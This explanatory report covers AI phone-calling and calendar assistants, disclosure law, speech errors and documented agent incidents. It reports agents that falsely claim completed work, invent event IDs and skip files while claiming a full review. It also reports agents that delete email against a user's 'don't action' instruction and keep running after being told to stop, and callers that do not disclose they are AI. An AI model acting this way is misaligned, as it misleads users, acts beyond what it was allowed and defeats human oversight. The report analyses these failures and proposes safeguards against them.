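Meta piloted phone calls by Muse in September and released them widely in November. The user names a task, and Muse makes a plan, which includes finding the business, its number and the details to pass on. Then it dials, works through the menu and waits on hold, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta’s Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you*. After the call, the user gets a transcript and a summary. Muse can call only American businesses.

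It is less clear what Muse may reveal or agree to. Da Costa's *Muse Now Lets AI Make Phone Calls to U.S. Businesses* points out that Meta had not published all its limits or its rules for handling calls when it released the feature more widely. A user can set Muse to ask for approval first. But Bland AI, which sells a phone service that people can connect to Muse, warns that permissions can persist for a task, a site or future actions. A user who approves a call to her dentist should therefore check whether she has approved only that call, because a standing permission could later let Muse call a client.

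Engadget describes a recreation of a Muse call in which the agent says it is transcribing the conversation but doesn't say it is an AI. A receptionist who heard only that opening might reasonably think a human assistant was taking notes. One recreated call can't establish what Muse does in general.

### From a voicemail to a promise

Google's Pixel phones can also screen calls from unknown numbers, and their Take a Message feature answers calls that the user misses or declines. According to Android Authority, the feature asks callers whether it can take a message and transcribes what they say. Google says all of this runs on the phone itself, which also checks the message for spam and suggests next steps.

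Call Notes does something similar for calls that the user takes herself. It notifies the participants, transcribes the conversation and summarises it. Google's *Use Call Notes in Phone app* explains that the summary picks out dates, times and next steps, and that the user can tap a next step to add it to her calendar. If the software mishears a date, it isn't added until she approves it, although she may well do so without remembering exactly what the caller said.

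When the client's office leaves its voicemail, the software records and transcribes the caller's question, then picks out the caller, the event, the new time and the request for an answer. Then it writes a next step. If it writes "Move client call to Thursday, 15:00", it turns the question into an order and removes Dana's choice, even though every detail is correct. "Answer the client about Thursday, 15:00" would leave the choice to Dana.

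An assistant that acts on its own next steps would then move the call, and it might never detect that it had followed a caller's instruction. Whether callers may give it instructions is a separate question.

If the client's office reaches the assistant live, the assistant also has to say something. These answers differ by only a few words:

- "I'll pass that on to Dana." The assistant promises only to deliver a message, which it can do by itself.
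- "Dana will call you back this afternoon." This commits an hour of Dana's day to being available, and she may be on a plane.
- "Dana has something at three, but I can ask her." The office learns that she is busy. If the assistant adds that she is meeting Sam, it has given away more than the office needs.
- "Thursday at three works." The assistant has accepted for Dana and, without mentioning it, decided against Sam.

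The assistant goes from taking a message to making a promise at the second answer, which is probably earlier than most people would think. Once it promises a call back, the office may keep the line free or put off its other arrangements until Dana rings. A language model that has learned to be helpful on the phone will readily make that promise, which sounds like ordinary politeness. The fourth answer does more damage, whether or not it legally binds her, because the office will tell its own people about Thursday as soon as the call ends.

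The assistant can avoid all this by giving the first answer and asking when Dana needs to reply by. The office then knows what to expect, and Dana gets the deadline with the message.

### Errors that come with speech

An assistant can misunderstand an email, but it has the sender's exact words, while on a phone call it has to work out the words from audio. Leviathan and Matias note that people talk faster and less clearly to each other than to a machine, and that phone lines add noise, so speech recognition gets more words wrong.

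Transcription errors affect names, dates and numbers most, because the rest of the sentence rarely helps to correct them. The software can use context to change "Can we move the cool to Thursday?" to "call", but if it transcribes "the thirteenth" as "the thirtieth", the sentence still makes sense. It may also replace an unfamiliar name with a more common one that sounds similar, and then look up the wrong contact.

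Small error rates also add up. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software gets each digit of a phone number right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. It will then get all ten digits right only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). If the callback number has a wrong digit, Dana may be unable to reply even if the rest of the summary is perfect.

Even a perfect transcript can be ambiguous. In Leviathan and Matias's example, "Ok for 4" at a restaurant could mean four people or four o'clock, and the words that settle it may have come several sentences earlier. Speakers also correct themselves halfway through. In another of their examples, someone starts giving the opening hours for Friday, Saturday and Sunday, then realises that Sunday is different and starts again. Both versions end up in the transcript, and the software has to drop the first. Similarly, if a caller is interrupted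 after "212" and asked to start over, the software must not write down 212 twice.

When the assistant calls a busy restaurant, it may also hear a customer at the counter, as GeekRadar points out, and that customer's "yes" isn't an answer to the assistant. Google uses specialised audio and timing models to handle such situations, but its account of the system gives no success rate for bookings in noisy restaurants. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google concedes the agent still makes mistakes. Without published rates, a user can't tell how much reliability she loses when her assistant phones a business instead of writing to it.

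Repeating the details back catches many of these errors. It works better if the assistant gives the same information in two ways, such as the weekday and the date, because a mistake in one will usually create a mismatch. But reading back a request can sound like accepting it. If the assistant replies "So that's Thursday the twelfth at three", the client's office may thank it and hang up, believing the call has moved. The assistant also has to say whether the new time is confirmed: "You'd like Thursday the twelfth at three, and Dana hasn't confirmed that yet."

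Unforeseen questions are harder to guard against. The receptionist might ask whether Dana is bringing the new figures, or why she can't do three o'clock. Nothing in the calendar answers the first question, and answering the second would expose Sam. A language model can produce a plausible reply to either, and having to respond within a second makes it harder to check first. It helps that the receptionist knows she is talking to a machine. "I'm an AI assistant and I don't know, but I'll ask her" is a good answer, and few receptionists would expect more.

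After the call, the assistant can send the office a short written message with the day, the time, the time zone and whether Dana has agreed. The office can then correct any mistakes before Thursday.

### Saying that the caller is a machine

When Google announced Duplex, it promised to be transparent about the purpose of its calls and to experiment with ways of doing so, but it did not promise to tell people they were talking to software. The Verge's *Google is being vague with disclosure in early real-world Duplex calls* (2018) reports that VentureBeat recorded an early Duplex call to a restaurant in November 2018 in which the system never identified itself as automated. Faisal's claim that Duplex has identified itself since its earliest public tests is therefore overstated. Both of Google's current products tell the other person at the start of the call that they are talking to software.

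Companies have a commercial reason to be vague about whether a caller is an AI. Tom's Guide reports that many businesses hang up on Muse because they are tired of bots and afraid of spam. An assistant that sounds human and doesn't say it is an AI will probably complete more calls. This benefits the user, but the receptionist loses the chance to decide whether to talk to a machine, or to be more careful about what it might have misheard.

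Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of AI systems that interact with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the start of the interaction, unless this is already obvious. The Act set this duty to begin in August 2026. Because the duty falls on the maker, a user like Dana can't waive it by asking her assistant to sound like her.

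American federal law regulates the voice instead. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that this includes AI-generated voices. Outside emergencies, such a call to a mobile phone requires the recipient's prior consent. Congress was mainly concerned with mass calling, but the wording doesn't depend on the number of calls. So if an assistant calls a plumber's mobile about one leaking tap, it matters whether the plumber has consented. Calls to an office landline are less of a problem, because the consent rule for landlines mainly protects homes. The commission's rules also require an artificial-voice message to identify at the start who is responsible for the call. An assistant could do that by giving Dana's name and still leave the receptionist thinking a person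 is speaking.

US federal law generally allows recording a call if one party agrees, while some states, including California, require everyone's agreement for confidential calls. These rules were designed for human parties, so it isn't clear that Dana can agree as a party when only her assistant is speaking. An assistant that records or transcribes should therefore ask for permission, or at least announce that it is doing so.

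Google's products mostly announce that a call is being recorded. Its phones play a notice by default when the user records a call, according to Google's *9 Pixel features for even easier phone calls*. For AI notes in its business phone service, Google treats people who stay on the line after the announcement as having acknowledged it, and advises anyone who objects to hang up. A court could require more than this company practice. Hanging up is also a poor option for a small business, which would have to turn away a customer to avoid being recorded.

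A business can opt out of these calls by telling Google's system during a call or by changing a setting in its Business Profile. Google says it also limits repeated calls for the same information and avoids calling late at night or early in the morning.

Google leaves out Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. Its help page for businesses already listed the same five states in April 2026, when customers started such calls from Search or Maps, and Rijo found them again in a footnote to the November announcement. Google gives no reason in either place. A strict rule on consent to recording can't be the whole explanation, because California has one and is not on the list.

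## Errors in calendar work and where they come from

An assistant can understand a request and pick the right meeting to move, but still leave the user with a wrong calendar. Misheard dates and misjudged priorities are errors that occur before the assistant changes anything. Most of the errors below occur later, while the assistant is making the change or telling the user about it.

The best-documented cases of 2026 come from people who gave an agent access to their own accounts and then described what happened. Three of them, Claire Vo, Summer Yue and Chris Boyd, used OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot and Moltbot), an open-source agent that people can run on their own computer and instruct through a chat app. Yue's case involved email and Boyd's involved text messages, but both are relevant to calendars because such an agent handles mail and meetings in the same loop, with the same model and conversation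 record, and only the tool it uses at the end differs.

### Wrong dates and time zones

In *My 24 Hours with Clawdbot (aka Moltbot)*, Claire Vo (2026) describes giving the agent write access to her family's shared calendar and asking it to add basketball games and recurring piano practices. The agent confidently confirmed the new events in the chat, but every one was a day off. It later explained that it had worked out the weekdays itself, even though the calendar software supplied them.

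A language model generates an explanation of its own mistake the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not describe what really happened. But this explanation is plausible. Finding the weekday of a date takes arithmetic, so ordinary code should also turn "next Thursday" into a date.

Reading the events back would have revealed the shift, but only if they were compared with the original request. Suppose Dana's assistant hears "Thursday" in a voicemail and wrongly takes it to mean the thirteenth. It can find the mistake by comparing the event's weekday with the word "Thursday" in the voicemail, but not by checking the event against its own notes, since both have the same wrong date. ChatPRD's *How to Safely Delegate Calendar Scheduling to an AI Agent*, a guide based on Vo's trial, recommends comparing every field with the email the event came from.

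A meeting can appear at the wrong time even when the agent sends the correct time and time zone. Lhotka (2026) described such a case in *An Agentic Tale*, published on his blog under the byline of the agent, RockBot. The story is partly comic, but it includes the values that the calendar returned. RockBot's user wanted a roundtable at 16:00 Central Time, and the agent sent that time with the zone America/Chicago. The MCP server between the agent and the calendar dropped the zone without giving an error and treated 16:00 as UTC, the reference time from which local times are calculated. Chicago was five hours behind UTC that day, so the event appeared at 11:00.

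Stating the time zone is good advice because it prevents the more obvious error of letting the software assume one. Here the agent had stated the time zone, but the meeting was still wrong. Only reading the event back revealed that the calendar listed a start of 16:00 UTC and 11:00 local time.

RockBot's planned solution was to convert the time itself and send 21:00 UTC. That works for a single meeting if the time is labeled UTC. If the agent had sent 21:00 labeled as Chicago time, the same request would have created a meeting at 9 p.m. once someone repaired the server. A weekly meeting also needs a named time zone, because a series set in UTC shifts by an hour in Chicago when the clocks change.

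### Finished work that nobody checks

In July 2026, a reviewer tried to use Outlook's calendar agent, which Microsoft had introduced in April, to schedule the workouts from an eight-week cycling plan grouped by week. *The Sadly Unfulfilled Promise of the Outlook Calendar Agent*, from Office 365 IT Pros, reports that the agent correctly identified two separate rides in the first week but couldn't handle the whole plan.

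On the next attempt, the assistant asked for one confirmation instead of two, although it normally asks for one per event. The reviewer then found that it had put both rides in the same slot on Friday. Explicitly telling it not to double-book didn't help, and after several more attempts the reviewer gave up, concluding that a short script would be faster.

The confirmation didn't prevent the error because users confirm an event before they can see the result, and approving events one at a time doesn't show them how the events fit together. Each ride was fine by itself, and the only clue to the error was the missing second question.

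The reviewer found it odd that the agent couldn't inspect its own work. After the change, it only needed to check the week for overlaps, as calendar programs have long done. But an agent's loop can end as soon as the tool returns a success code. That code means only that the tool accepted the request, as it did with RockBot's meeting at 11:00. Unless the developer adds a step that rereads the calendar, or the model happens to reread it, the user will be the first to find the error.

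*STAGE-Claw* (2026), which tests agents on realistic jobs involving calendars, notes, reminders and email, finds the same weakness across many tasks. In 95.4% of failed runs, the agent left out a change, made it incompletely or sent it to the wrong place. Verification failures, including mistakes about time zones and deadlines, appeared in 59.2% of failed runs. The figures overlap because a run could have several errors.

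After making the changes, Dana's assistant would have to check more of the calendar than the event it meant to move. The client call should appear only once, on Thursday at 15:00, and not on Friday. Sam's one-to-one should be in its new slot, and next week's one-to-one should still be at its usual time. An assistant that used the identifier for the whole series of one-to-ones would pass the first two checks but fail the third, because it would have moved next week's meeting too.

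### Reports of success that are false

RockBot made a worse error before it made any of the wrong entries. The agent told its user that it had deleted the old event and created the new one, but it had not called the calendar tool. It also gave the user a 26-character event ID that it had invented.

An assistant can say it has moved a meeting when it hasn't, because the same model writes both the tool calls and the message to the user, and nothing ensures that they match. "Done, I've moved it" is a natural reply to a request to move a meeting, whether or not a tool call came first. Training may make the problem worse. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what they believe a grader will reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty.

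Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false reports of success in nearly 10,000 simulated customer-service conversations with eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. When a task failed, the agent claimed to have completed it 45% of the time for airline tasks and 47% for retail tasks. Because most tasks succeeded, these false claims occurred in about a tenth of all conversations in each field (for airlines, 45% of the 393 failures in 1,797 conversations).

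In a third field, telecoms, the simulated customer could check the result independently, and only 3% of failures ended in a false claim. This suggests that agents make fewer such claims when someone else can check the result, though Advani cautions that establishing the cause would require more settings of this kind. In a separate set of personal tasks, including email and calendar work, agents running on older models such as GPT-4o claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs in which they reported a result.

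Newer models still skip material they were asked to check, often without saying so. Smyth and colleagues asked twelve of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files that fitted comfortably within what the models could read. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent didn't open every file, even though reading a single line counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. These were not calendar tasks, but the same failure could occur in one. For example, Dana might ask whether anyone on a project is away next week, and the assistant might check only three of the five calendars and tell her that everybody is available.

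Assistants sometimes report work they haven't done. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deceptive behaviour under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its permitted queries during a Gmail clean-up without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

Having a second language model read the transcript is a poor safeguard against false reports of success. Advani tried five models as judges, with several kinds of prompt. Given one false report and one true one, none of the models could pick out the false one more than about 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The judges relied too much on confident wording, which is common in false reports.

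The check has to use the calendar itself. The software around the model can look up the event ID, and an invented one will return nothing. The software can also compile the list of changes from the calendar, so that the model writes only the sentences around it. If the list is empty, Dana doesn't get a message that her meeting has moved.

### Changes that repeat

RockBot's first real attempt put the roundtable at 11:00. The agent repeated the same request and got the same result, until the user counted four wrong entries. It reported deleting the misplaced event before trying again, but the entries kept accumulating, so the deletions seem to have failed too.

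The calendar tool that Vo's agent used couldn't create recurring events, so the agent entered many single appointments on the wrong days. While Vo was deleting them, the agent created some again. Perhaps it was comparing the calendar with its own list and treating the deleted appointments as missing.

An agent can also get stuck repeating an action that has already failed. *ClawBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday online tasks, including offering four possible times for an hour-long meeting. On that task, Gemini 3 Flash got stuck at the grid of times and time zones. It sent essentially the same invalid command in 125 of its 163 turns, until its 25 minutes ran out.

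That wasted time but did no other harm, because the software rejected each command. RockBot's calls all went through, so a limit on consecutive errors would have stopped Gemini but not RockBot. An assistant therefore also needs a limit on changes to the same event. Two changes within an hour might be reasonable, after which the assistant would have to stop and tell the user what it finds on the calendar. Outlook has a similar but looser limit of five automatic moves. Even five would be a lot for Sam, because a calendar that notifies guests sends them another email with each correction. An assistant could also avoid most duplicates by searching for an existing event before creating one.

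Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had an extreme case of an action that kept repeating. He first used OpenClaw for a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts, he told Bloomberg in a report The Star published as *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). Boyd called the software dangerous and changed its code to reduce the risks. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that it was "simply not done yet".

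Neither of them explained why the agent kept sending messages, but a limit works even when the cause is unknown. If the messaging tool had refused to send one person more than five messages an hour, Boyd's wife would have received only five. The tool has to enforce this limit itself, because a model that is already repeating itself can't be relied on to count its messages.

### An instruction lost in a summary

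Summer Yue directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, so her job is to get AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an AI agent, to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Simon Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent then began deleting email without asking her.

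The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation outgrows that limit, the software replaces the older part with a summary and the agent continues from there. By Yue's account, the summary left out her instruction. The agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to its later messages, which Yue shared and which appear in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

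Two research papers describe the same weakness. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example much like Yue's. A user asks for suggestions and tells the agent not to act yet, but the summary records this as a task to delete promotional mail. When the user says to continue, the agent deletes ten emails. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real sessions between programmers and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

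Lost rules are also harder to recover than lost details from a file or calendar. An agent can reopen the file or calendar, but a rule the user typed once may exist only in the conversation. If Dana writes in March that nobody is to move Sam's one-to-ones without asking her, the assistant may have lost that rule by June, even though it can still read the whole calendar.

One remedy is to store such rules separately and add them to the conversation again after each summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes a program that extracts them for this purpose. However, the model could still ignore a rule it has been given. It is safer for the software that carries out the tool calls to block any deletion unless the user's approval is on record, because this check works even if the summary left out the rule.

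Yue also couldn't stop the agent. At 6:00 p.m. she asked it from her phone what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times. It kept running commands, so she had to run to the computer to end the processes.

Her posts don't explain why the messages had no effect. They may have waited in a queue behind the running commands, or the model may have received them and continued. Either way, a stop control should act directly on the software that executes the tool calls rather than rely on a message to the model. It should work from the phone, because most users will first see signs of trouble there. It should also list what has already changed, because stopping between two moves can leave Dana double-booked.

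When Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This is weak evidence against her explanation that the instruction was gone, because her question had just repeated the rule and the agent could agree without having retained anything. The agent also promised that it wouldn't happen again and wrote the rule into its memory. The promise does nothing by itself, and the written rule helps only if the software shows it to the model next time.

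### Sending where the user wanted a draft

During her trial, Vo also asked her agent to email some podcast guests about rescheduling. She expected a draft, but the agent sent the emails immediately. Lenny's Newsletter's *I gave Clawdbot (aka Moltbot) full access to my computer* attributes this to her wording, since she hadn't explicitly asked to review a draft. The agent also sent the emails as if Vo had written them, even though she had given it a separate name and email address.

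The agent arguably did what she asked. "Email the guests" is an instruction to send something, and a human assistant who knew her well might have sent it too. But people have become used to chatbots, which respond to the same request with text that they can copy, edit or ignore. Software with a tool for sending email can act on the request by sending the message.

When a request could mean either drafting an email or sending it, the assistant should choose the reading that does less harm if it is wrong. The user can delete an unwanted draft with a click, but she can't take back an email that a guest has read. This is also the only error here that a later check can't repair. If Vo had read the emails back a minute later, she would have found the mistake sooner, but her guests would already have seen them. A short delay before sending, with a notification on her phone that let her cancel, would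 have helped.

Calendar invitations carry the same risk. An assistant can avoid it by creating the event without guests, reading it back, and adding the guests only once the details are right. If Outlook's agent had put two client meetings in one slot instead of two bicycle rides, these steps would have kept the clients from seeing the mistake.

### What tests with a fixed set of tasks find

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 office tasks, 60 of which used a working copy of Google Calendar. One calendar task required the agent to create a shared calendar, give a co-organiser access, add a meteor shower viewing party, find a time when a colleague was free and delete a cancelled event. Most of the tasks didn't supply the identifiers the agent needed, so it had to look them up first.

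A program compared the calendar before and after each task. Every expected change earned a point, but a single unexpected change reduced the score for the whole task to zero. An agent that made eight of the ten expected changes but also deleted an unrelated event scored zero. That seems right for calendars, since eight correct changes don't make up for deleting a meeting that the user then misses.

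Calendar scores ranged from 41.4 out of 100 for Llama 4 Scout to 87.5 for DeepSeek V3.2. Most of the nine models were inexpensive ones from 2025, so the scores don't show what the best current models can do. The findings about recovery from errors may stay relevant longer. Runs in which the agent repeated the same call scored lower, and runs in which it looked up the correct value scored higher; each pattern held for eight of the nine models. Repetition may be more a symptom of a difficult task than a cause of failure, but it is a useful warning sign either way.

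Assistants need to look things up because people rarely refer to events by the identifiers software uses. Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) reports on a calendar test in which agents had to give a colleague access to "Bob's project calendar". They succeeded 89% of the time when given the calendar's exact identifier and 41% of the time when given only a description. In 500 failed tool calls, agents chose the wrong tool 23% of the time and the right tool with wrong arguments 51% of the time. Turing sells training environments of this kind and doesn't name the models, so its numbers call for some caution. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* repeats the success rates as a general drop from about 90% on explicit tasks to about 40% on ambiguous ones, although Turing gives them for one example.

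The request "Move Friday's client call" also describes an event without giving its identifier. If Dana has calls with two clients on Friday, the assistant has to find both events and compare them with the name in the voicemail before it uses either identifier.

The lowest scores come from *EmailBench* (2026), which tested eight model configurations on 206 office scenarios. The configurations passed 8.3% to 25% of the scenarios that required calendar changes, compared with 46.7% to 73.3% of those that required writing messages. The calendar results are all multiples of one-twelfth, so there were probably only twelve calendar scenarios, of which the best configuration passed three. That is too few to rank the configurations reliably, but the gap between calendar changes and messages is wide enough to take seriously. These figures aren't comparable with the scores from Agent-Diff, which gives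 credit for partly finished tasks.

### Comparing the calendar before and after

The scoring method in Agent-Diff would also work as a check in daily use. Before Dana's assistant changes anything, it saves a list of her events for the coming weeks and writes down the changes it expects to make. If she has chosen to postpone her one-to-one with Sam, it writes down two changes: the client call moves from Friday at 10:00 to Thursday at 15:00, and this week's one-to-one moves to Monday at 11:00. Afterwards, it reads the calendar again and checks that only those two events have changed, and as expected.

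If an expected change is missing, a tool call failed or the assistant never made one. An unplanned change may be a duplicate or an edit to the whole series. Ordinary code can compare the expected and actual changes in a fraction of a second. This check would have exposed RockBot's invented event as well as its four real ones. It would also have exposed the two rides on Friday if the expected changes had included two different times.

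Comparing the calendar with the expected changes doesn't show whether the plan was right, so the expected changes should come from the words of the voicemail. A colleague might also accept an invitation or move a meeting while the assistant is working, so the assistant should tell Dana about any unexpected difference rather than automatically reverse it.

### Why the cases give no error rate

Five people's bad experiences can show that an error is possible, and sometimes how it came about, but not how often it happens, because calculating a rate also requires the number of times the assistant did the job. Nobody knows how many inboxes OpenClaw tidied without trouble in the week it deleted Yue's email. Public records of incidents also leave out this kind of number. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, records the event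 and the kind of harm but not how many people were using the program.

The published cases are also unrepresentative. People write about an agent that deletes hundreds of emails, especially if the victim works on AI safety, but seldom about one that adds an appointment correctly. This makes failures look more common than they are. On the other hand, errors that are hard to notice rarely get reported. If an assistant moves a one-to-one for no good reason, Sam may be the only person who notices.

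The cases are also not independent. Vo, Boyd and Yue all used the same new program within about a month, so one weakness in it could have contributed to more than one case. News reports also differ on the details. The Daily Star reported that all 500 of Boyd's messages went to random contacts, but The Star reported that they went mainly to Boyd and his wife.

A user can get a better estimate by counting her assistant's changes and how many she had to correct. Even if the assistant makes *n* independent changes without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 60 changes without an error, Dana's assistant could still be getting about one in 20 wrong, which would mean roughly one error a week for someone who moves several meetings a day.

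The calculation is also valid only if the next change resembles the earlier ones. Yue had weeks of good results, but her test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so more successful tests there could not have revealed the error.

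## When to act, when to ask and when to leave things alone

An assistant that gets one change in 20 wrong may be good enough for reminders but not for client calls. Before it acts, it has to weigh how likely it is to be right against how much harm a mistake would do, and consider whether asking the user would help. Researchers have worked on this problem since the early 1990s, and two of the early systems handled calendars.

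### Two thresholds

In *Learning Interface Agents* (1993), Maes and Kozierok describe a calendar agent they built at the MIT Media Lab. It watched how its user responded to meeting invitations and stored every case. For each new invitation, it found the most similar stored cases, for example the closest five, and used them to predict the user's response. It also computed a confidence level, which was high if those cases closely resembled the new one and the user had responded the same way in all of them.

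The user set two thresholds for this confidence. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested a response, which she could accept or ignore. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it responded without asking and listed the action in a report. She could set both separately for each kind of action, with a higher do-it threshold for actions harder to reverse.

The confidence level measured similarity to past cases, so a confidence of 0.8 didn't mean the agent would be right eight times out of ten. To choose sensible thresholds, the user could look at a graph of the agent's confidence in its past right and wrong predictions. Maes and Kozierok tested seven such agents with simulated users on several months of meeting problems. Most of the agents' predictions were eventually right, and the agents had low confidence in almost all the wrong ones. Maes and Kozierok expected the agents to learn more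 slowly from real users, who are less consistent.

The graph shows how often the agent would be wrong above a given threshold, but not what error rate is acceptable, because that depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### LookOut

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, brought the harm from mistakes into the decision about whether an assistant should act. His example was LookOut, a system that worked on top of Outlook. Whenever the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something or see her calendar. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked her whether she wanted help, or acted without asking.

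When it went ahead, LookOut worked out the date of the event, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. It counted from the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. If it couldn't identify a time, it opened the calendar at the relevant week instead of guessing. As a general rule, Horvitz recommends that software do less when the right action is uncertain, but do it correctly, so that the user has less to undo.

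The same reasoning applies to LookOut and Dana's assistant, but their mistakes have very different consequences. A wrong action by LookOut wasted a few seconds of the user's time and nobody else saw it, whereas Dana's assistant could email Sam by mistake.

### The rule

Horvitz gives a value to each combination of what the software does and what the user wants. The calculation is simpler if doing nothing counts as zero and everything else is measured against it. It then needs four quantities:

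- *p* is the probability that the user wants the change.
- *b* is the benefit of making the change if she wants it.
- *L* is the loss from making the change if she doesn't want it.
- *c* is the cost of asking her.

Suppose for now that she always answers in time and reads the question properly. The three choices are then worth, on average:

- acting: *pb* − (1 − *p*)*L*
- asking: *pb* − *c*
- doing nothing: 0

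The assistant makes the change only if she says yes, so she gets the benefit *b* with probability *p*. She has the bother of answering, *c*, either way. Asking is therefore worth *pb* − *c* on average.

The assistant should ask rather than do nothing if *pb* is greater than *c*, which means *p* is above *c*/*b*. It should act without asking if the expected loss from a wrong change, (1 − *p*)*L*, is less than *c*, which means *p* is above 1 − *c*/*L*. For example, if *b* = 10, *L* = 90 and *c* = 3, the assistant should leave things alone when *p* is below 0.30, ask when it is between 0.30 and about 0.97, and act when it is higher.

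The benefit *b* doesn't appear in the upper limit. Even if Dana would gain a great deal from a change, that is no reason to skip the question, because she gets the same benefit after saying yes. (This stops being true if her answer might come too late.)

A question is also most useful when *p* is at the threshold for acting without asking, *L*/(*b* + *L*), which is 0.90 here. An assistant that couldn't ask would act above that threshold and leave the calendar alone below it. Being able to ask therefore gains 5 points at *p* = 0.5 and 9 points at *p* = 0.9, before subtracting the penalty for asking. An assistant that asked only when it was most uncertain, at around *p* = 0.5, would skip its most useful questions.

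*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a general version of the rule that also works with more than two possible answers. The model estimates how good its best choice would be after each possible answer and averages these values. It asks the question only if that average exceeds the value of its best choice now by more than the burden of asking. In tests that included a guessing game, medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative kept asking until the model's confidence passed a fixed threshold, which had to be retuned whenever the task or the burden of asking changed. The general rule takes both into account.

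### Applying the rule to Sam's meeting

Suppose Dana's assistant could give the client Thursday at 15:00 and postpone Sam's one-to-one to Monday. If Dana wants this, the benefit is 10, since the client is satisfied and she has less to arrange. If she doesn't, the loss is 90, since it causes trouble for Sam and the client's office and Dana has to take back both messages. Asking her first is a loss of 3. The units are arbitrary, and only the ratios matter.

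| Probability that Dana wants the move | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | **0** | −1 | −70 |
| 0.80 | 0 | **5** | −10 |
| 0.95 | 0 | **6.5** | 5 |
| 0.98 | 0 | 6.8 | **8** |

If Dana has put clients ahead of internal meetings in eight of ten similar clashes, *p* is about 0.8 and the assistant should ask. If *p* is 0.2, it shouldn't even suggest postponing Sam, but it still has to give her the voicemail.

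The limits depend on the circumstances. If Dana had never postponed this one-to-one, *L* might be only 30, and the assistant could act at any probability above 0.90. For the reminder to buy milk, *b* and *L* might both be 2. Asking would then not be worth 3 points of Dana's attention, and the assistant should do whatever she more likely wants. In general, asking is never the best choice if *c* is more than *bL*/(*b* + *L*), which is 9 in Sam's case.

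An assistant also has less need to ask when the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes such corrections in its calculation. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, its method often rated asking a question no better than answering immediately and being corrected. The assistant also has less need to ask before making a change that only Dana can see than before emailing Sam. If it marks Thursday at 16:00 as tentatively busy in her calendar, the penalty for a mistake might be 4, and it can go ahead whenever *p* is above 0.29.

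The assistant can use this difference by splitting the job. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act unprompted, lists a reversible alternative as one option for an unsure assistant, alongside suggesting, asking, observing further and staying silent. Dana's assistant could hold 16:00 for the counter-offer now and leave Sam's meeting where it is until she answers.

### When *p* is too high

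If the assistant overestimates *p*, it will act when it should ask. Suppose it estimates *p* at 0.98 for a group of changes, but Dana wants only 80% of them. It will make them all without asking, even though acting is worth −10 per change on average and asking would have been worth 5.

Language models tend to be overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked each model how likely its solutions were to be correct. GPT-5.2 Codex's average estimate was 73%, but it was right 35% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and was right 22% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and was right 27% of the time. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that models also overestimated their chances, by 13 to 41 percentage points, when asked before starting command-line tasks.

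These are estimates of technical success, whereas Dana's assistant has to estimate what she wants. A single confidence score can easily mix the two. An assistant might be 95% sure that it can move the meeting correctly and have little idea whether it should. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore had models report two numbers at each step: confidence in the next action, and doubt about whether the request was complete. If the doubt passed a threshold, the agent asked the user. Half the tasks lacked necessary details. In simulated household tasks, this method scored 73% higher than one with a single confidence score. The score combined the share of incomplete requests the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were necessary. However, the model still estimates its own doubt, so it can be overconfident that a request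 is complete.

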